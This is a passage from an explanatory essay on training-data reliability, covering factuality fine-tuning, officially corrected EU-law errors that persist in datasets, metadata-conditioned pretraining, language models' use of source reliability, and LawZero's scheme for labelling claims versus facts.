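The proof doesn't explain every error. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for a base model to invent facts that usually appear several times in its training data, such as references to books and articles. So invented court citations may have other causes, at least when the real decisions are widely cited.

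### When accurate text makes a model less accurate

Developers usually follow the main training with *fine-tuning*, a shorter round on a smaller set of examples. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested which examples make a model most accurate. The researchers fine-tuned three models, each with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, on biographies, plots of books and films, and definitions of medical terms. They trained some versions on Wikipedia text, which they treated as correct, and others on text the model had written itself, from which they had removed some claims.

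Another program then compared the models' answers about new people, plots and terms with Wikipedia. Averaged across the three models, these shares of their claims had support:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 30% | 37% |
| Wikipedia text | 41% | 27% | 50% |
| The model's own text, with claims chosen at random | 46% | 46% | 43% |
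| The model's own text, keeping claims that Wikipedia supports | 63% | 59% | 58% |
| The model's own text, keeping claims that a *probe* rated as true | 68% | 61% | 65% |

The *probe* in the last row is a simple program that reads the model's internal state while it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true. Choosing claims with the probe worked best, even though some of the claims it kept were false.

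The likely reason is that correct text can contain many facts the model doesn't know, and training on them teaches it to confidently state things it doesn't know. For plots, two of the three models were less accurate after fine-tuning on Wikipedia than with no fine-tuning. According to a review of earlier research in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), fine-tuning on widely known facts tends to produce more accurate models than fine-tuning on obscure ones.

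Accuracy still matters, because when the models learned from their own text, removing claims that Wikipedia did not support raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 46% to 63%. The probe also depended on outside evidence, since the researchers had trained it on claims already checked against Wikipedia. The gains over the original models come partly from shorter answers. One model's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to answer more than a quarter of the time.

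These models were small by current standards, and the results may not extend to pretraining, where a model first acquires its knowledge. For fine-tuning, though, the results are evidence against choosing filings for their accuracy alone, since a typical filing is full of facts the model has never seen.

BeanCounter's file of known frauds would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on that file and another on filings by similar companies with no known fraud, then test both on business facts that neither file contains. The style, subject and legal penalties would be similar, so a difference in accuracy would probably come from the false statements. Ponnock's models learned most of what they could from 200 million tokens, so the fraud file's 300 million should be enough to affect a small model. The difference might be slight, because even a fraudulent company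 reports most facts correctly.

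## Corrected errors and source labels in training data

Official text is reliable partly because errors are corrected after publication. Companies restate their accounts, journals retract papers and governments fix misprints in laws. These corrections help people who look up the current version, but they help a language model only if they reach its training data.

### Corrections to EU law

When the European Union finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a *corrigendum*, a notice of how the passage should read, and leaves the original publication unchanged. The EU's legal website offers consolidated versions that include the corrections, but anyone who builds a dataset from the laws as first published will copy the mistakes.

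Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal models, for errors that had been officially corrected in the French, Italian or English version of a law. Gracia could distinguish the wrong wording from the right wording for 2,082 corrections. In 1,989 of these cases (95.5%), the dataset still had the wrong wording.

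That percentage is less surprising because Gracia found no corrigenda in the dataset. It is the share of known errors that remain, not an error rate. About 2,000 errors among hundreds of thousands of documents would still mean a very low error rate per claim. The search rule failed its first accuracy test, getting 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia revised the rule, and it got all 30 cases right in a new sample.

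In a random sample of 100 of the errors, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding changes of scope, the most debatable category, leaves 20. The French version of one directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year instead of two. The Italian version of another applied a rule to companies with an average of 500 employees instead of more than 500.

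At least 124 of 1,764 errors (7%) also appeared in a large collection of French and Italian web pages, mostly on sites the EU doesn't run. A further check lowered the count to about 116. Of 2,321 officially corrected errors in Internet standards, Gracia found 60 in a sample of English web pages, but only two remained under a stricter rule about dates.

The same study matched 38,422 retracted papers against peS2o, a collection of scientific articles for training models, and estimated that about 12,200 of them are in it. For 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction, so a model trained on peS2o can't learn about it from that data. A retracted paper isn't necessarily false. Retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers and duplicate publication for 10%, and a paper published twice may be accurate.

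### What models answer about corrected passages

Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the published and corrected laws, and asked five models to answer them without any documents. The models had between 7 billion and 235 billion parameters, and none was among the leading models of late 2026. Only one of the 295 answers was a form of "I don't know," and more than half matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version. The uncertainty range is wide, from 31% to 60%, because the five models answered the same questions.

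Guessing between the two versions would produce about 50% errors, so Gracia next showed the models both passages and asked which one applied:

| What the models saw | Share of choices that were correct |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The two passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| The same, with each passage dated and marked as the original or the corrigendum | 92.9% |

With the dates and marks, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and the smallest 65%. Without them, the larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. The labelled test was easy because the prompt identified one passage as coming from a corrigendum. It shows that models can use a label in a prompt, but a label in training data might not have the same effect.

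Gracia also tried to show that the datasets cause the wrong answers but could not. One test compared a legal model, trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model it was built from. Gracia had predicted that the legal model would favor the erroneous wording at least 5 percentage points more often. It favored that wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model, a difference that chance could explain. The five models may therefore have learned the wrong versions elsewhere or guessed.

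The study's main weakness is that a single AI model, Claude, did all the reading, classifying and judging. Further sessions of Claude checked the results, but they could easily repeat its mistakes. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review how serious the errors were, but instead used two other AI systems, which could see Claude's classifications. The only human reviewer was a law student who looked at a few examples. Gracia also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops knowledge software for companies and the measurement tool used in the study. However, Gracia registered the predictions in advance, reported the ones that failed and published the data, so others can repeat the counts.

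### Amended company filings

Nobody risks a fine or prison for a misprint in an EU directive, so these results on EU law are no evidence about whether liability makes text accurate. But corrections to company filings appear in a similar way. When a company amends its annual report, the SEC's database stores the amendment as a separate document and keeps the original. A "little r" restatement, which appears only in a later report, may leave even less of a trace.

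A collection of filings would usually contain the amendments too, unless removing near-duplicates discards them, as could happen in BeanCounter. The model would then see two versions of the same passage with no sign of which one applies, as in Gracia's side-by-side test. The remedy Gracia proposes for laws, a field that points from each document to its correction, would be fairly easy to apply to amended reports because their form name, 10-K/A, already identifies them as amendments. For "little r" revisions, someone would have to compare each year's figures with those in later reports.

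### Filtering, weighting and labeling

A developer who thinks some documents are more reliable than others can use that information in several ways. *Filtering* removes the less reliable documents. *Weighting* keeps them but makes the more reliable ones count for more in training. *Labeling* marks each document with its estimated reliability so that the model can learn from the label. *Trust Functions* (2026), which trains a program to predict whether an automatically generated training answer is correct, notes that the program's scores can be used for either filtering or weighting.

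Filtering and weighting both change the average loss that training tries to reduce:

average loss = Σ(wᵢ × lossᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of document i. Ordinary training gives every document a weight of 1, and filtering gives the unwanted ones a weight of 0. Labeling changes the task from predicting the text to predicting the text given its label, without changing the weights.

Suppose a company reported revenue of $500 million and later corrected this to $450 million. Nine training documents contain the first figure and one contains the second. A model that fits this data perfectly will give each figure a probability equal to its weighted share:

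| Method | Probability of the corrected figure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% |
| Counting the correction 9 times | 50% |
| Counting the correction 81 times | 90% |
| Removing the nine documents | 100% |
| Labeling each document "current" or "superseded" | 100% if the question comes with the label "current", 10% if it has no label |

Removing the nine documents works best for this figure, but it also removes everything else in them, including the fact that the company once misreported its revenue. Counting the correction 81 times also counts the rest of that document 81 times. Labeling keeps all the information but may not help people who ask a question without a label.

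The example depends on knowing which report was corrected. Knowing which was written under liability wouldn't help, because the executives who signed the original report faced the same penalties as those who signed the correction. Filtering by liability would also discard most text about medicine or history, and weighting whole filings would give boilerplate as much extra influence as audited figures. A label does less damage than filtering or weighting if it turns out to be a poor guide to accuracy, because the model doesn't have to rely on it.

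### Training with labels

The usual way to train with labels is called *metadata conditioning*. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The loss covers only the document's own text, so the model learns to predict the text from the name but not to predict the name itself. The last 10% of training uses documents without names, because a model trained only with names does worse when a user's question comes without one.

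A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests after MeCo training on 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same amount. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues also tested filtering: training on the best-rated 70% of a larger pool of text gave an average of 56.0%. They don't conclude that labels are better than filters, because earlier filtering had already removed much of the poor text from the pool.

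One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Models scored 35.2% on it after ordinary training, 37.8% with the extra filtering and 38.5% with MeCo. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and asked at most 1,000 questions per test, so these gaps could be due to chance.

Users could also influence the model's answers by putting a website's address before a question. On one test of common knowledge, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. But replacing the addresses with meaningless codes during training made little difference, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. If so, a model could learn from a "company filing" label what filings sound like without learning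 whether they are true.

Later work found that the type of label matters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained similar models with full web addresses, topic labels or a rough score for educational quality. Only the web addresses sped up training. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Adding the quality score to the address canceled the benefit. When they tried MeCo, it did no better than ordinary training, perhaps because their data and tests differed from those in the original MeCo work.

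A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that a quality score at least ten times finer worked about as well as the web address, while the rough score still made no difference. A yes-or-no label for "written under legal liability" would be even rougher than that rough score. A finer label might distinguish an audited note from a forecast, but these studies measured general knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show whether such a label would make a model more truthful.

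### Can a model learn which label to trust?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested something closer to truthfulness. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training text contained questions and answers about the people, along with definitions of the aliases, each marked with one of two tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did. The tags were random strings, so the model could learn their reliability only from this pattern.

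The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small, but it grew when the tag more consistently indicated which definitions were right. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before, a result that remains unexplained.

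If larger models learn in the same way, they could learn from their training data how much to trust text with a liability label. But the model in this experiment learned which tag marked text that agreed with the rest of its training data, and such text isn't always true. News stories and investment blogs often repeat what a company wrote in its filings, so the filings would agree with other sources in the training data whether or not the original claim was correct.

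### Do models act on what they know about sources?

Models can already judge sources to some extent, but often fail to use those judgments. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used a language model to write documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites. The researchers gave these to other models with a web address attached and a warning to ignore untrustworthy sources. OpenAI's o3 still repeated a claim from fan fiction 99.8% of the time when no better source was available. When a Britannica-style article contradicted the story, o3 gave a wrong answer only 2.8% of the time. When o3 had to summarize both, 49% of its summaries included information from the fan fiction.

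When asked, all the models could identify the better sources. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant program from a fan fiction story in its summary.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked each model questions with numerical answers, then told it what answer a real, named news site had supposedly given. A sensible reader would change their estimate more for a reliable site. The size of the models' changes had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability rating and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favoring reliable sites.

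The models' limited knowledge of which sites are reliable explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site first, their ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.41. Giving ratings first also made the models favor reliable sites slightly more, but they still followed their own ratings only moderately. The researchers assigned true and false answers to sites regardless of reliability, so ignoring a site's name didn't make a model less accurate in this test, though it might in real use.

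Models do respond to broader differences between sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 11 of 13 models favored both types of institutional source tested over both types of individual source. A model may therefore favor a company's annual report over an anonymous post without using any information about securities law. That preference wouldn't help it distinguish the report from the same company's advertising, which is the comparison that matters for liability.

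Stating a source's reliability as a number helps some models judge how much to trust it, but not others. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the hint's source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time at 90%. The rates for GPT-5.4 were 7.4% and 9.6%. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved toward a source's answer even when the prompt stated that the source was right 0% of the time.

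A visible track record may work better. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models a log of river forecasts in which one villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. On new forecasts, every model gave the better forecaster more credence, by 15 to 41 points on a 100-point scale.

### "Someone wrote X" and "X is true"

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to create training data that distinguishes claims from facts. The main purpose is safety. LawZero hopes to build a system that predicts the world accurately without picking up the goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

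*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which every training record is one of two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that somebody made a statement, with the source, place of publication and date. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, rather than containing the claim alone.

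Most text falls into the second category. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even claims in scientific papers there. The system then has to explain why somebody wrote each statement, always considering the possibility that it is true. Users could ask either what a person would say or what is true.

A sworn statement would also be a communication act, because an oath gives a reason to believe a claim but doesn't make it a measurement. So would an audited figure, since the auditor's opinion is also a person's statement. Even records that look like measurements can be communication acts. A system that stored the Gujarat auditors' apparently invented readings as observations would have treated them as facts.

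Liability could still affect how much the system believes a statement. Suppose that half of companies meet their sales target and that all of these report it truthfully. A fraction f of the companies that missed the target falsely report meeting it. The probability that a report of success is true is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × f)

If f is 20%, the report is true 83% of the time. If the threat of prosecution reduces f to 5%, the report is true 95% of the time. The oath helps only as much as it reduces f. It would reduce f very little for the FBI's hair examiners, because most of them probably believed what they said. The system would also have to learn f from cases in which the truth came out, and most corporate fraud seems to stay hidden.

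Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion of the data must achieve but don't provide a finished method. They also assume that the system will tend to settle on true explanations, because one fact can explain many separate statements. But a shared mistake, such as the SPACs' treatment of their warrants, can also seem to be a fact that explains many separate statements.

### What a useful label would contain

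LawZero's records include the source, place and date of a statement, but the evidence on filings, tax returns and pollution audits suggests that a label should also record what kind of statement it is and who checked it. Such a label would have to apply to a passage and not a whole document. Here is how it might look for two sentences in the same invented annual report:

| Field | Sales figure | Sales forecast |
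|---|---|---|
| Statement type | Past result, in certified accounts | Prediction, with a safe harbor |
| Who checked it | An outside auditor, using a sample of contracts and payments | Nobody outside the company |
| Date | Filed in February 2025, about 2024 | Filed in February 2025, about 2026 |
| Later correction | Revised in February 2026, with a link to the new figure | None found as of December 2026 |

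A separate field for liability may be unnecessary because the statement type shows roughly which legal rules apply. The statement type could also mark opinions, sworn answers and the prophetic examples in patents. The field for who checked a statement should also record the evidence they used, because a bank's confirmation is stronger evidence than a manager's estimate.

The date field needs both the publication date and the period described, since a figure published in 2025 may describe 2024. The correction field should give the date of the last search for corrections, because finding none doesn't mean the statement is right. If only about a third of serious misstatements are discovered, most false figures would have no correction to link to.

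A model should also not treat a source label as proof that a claim is true or false. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) sensibly proposes that fact-checking systems judge whether a claim is true by the content of the evidence, and use labels only to set their confidence and decide whether to look for more evidence.

Filing dates and form names are already in the SEC's database, so developers could add those easily. Labeling the type of statement and who checked it is harder, because software would have to classify each passage and would sometimes mistake a forecast for a result. A developer could estimate how often this happens by having people check a random sample of the labels.
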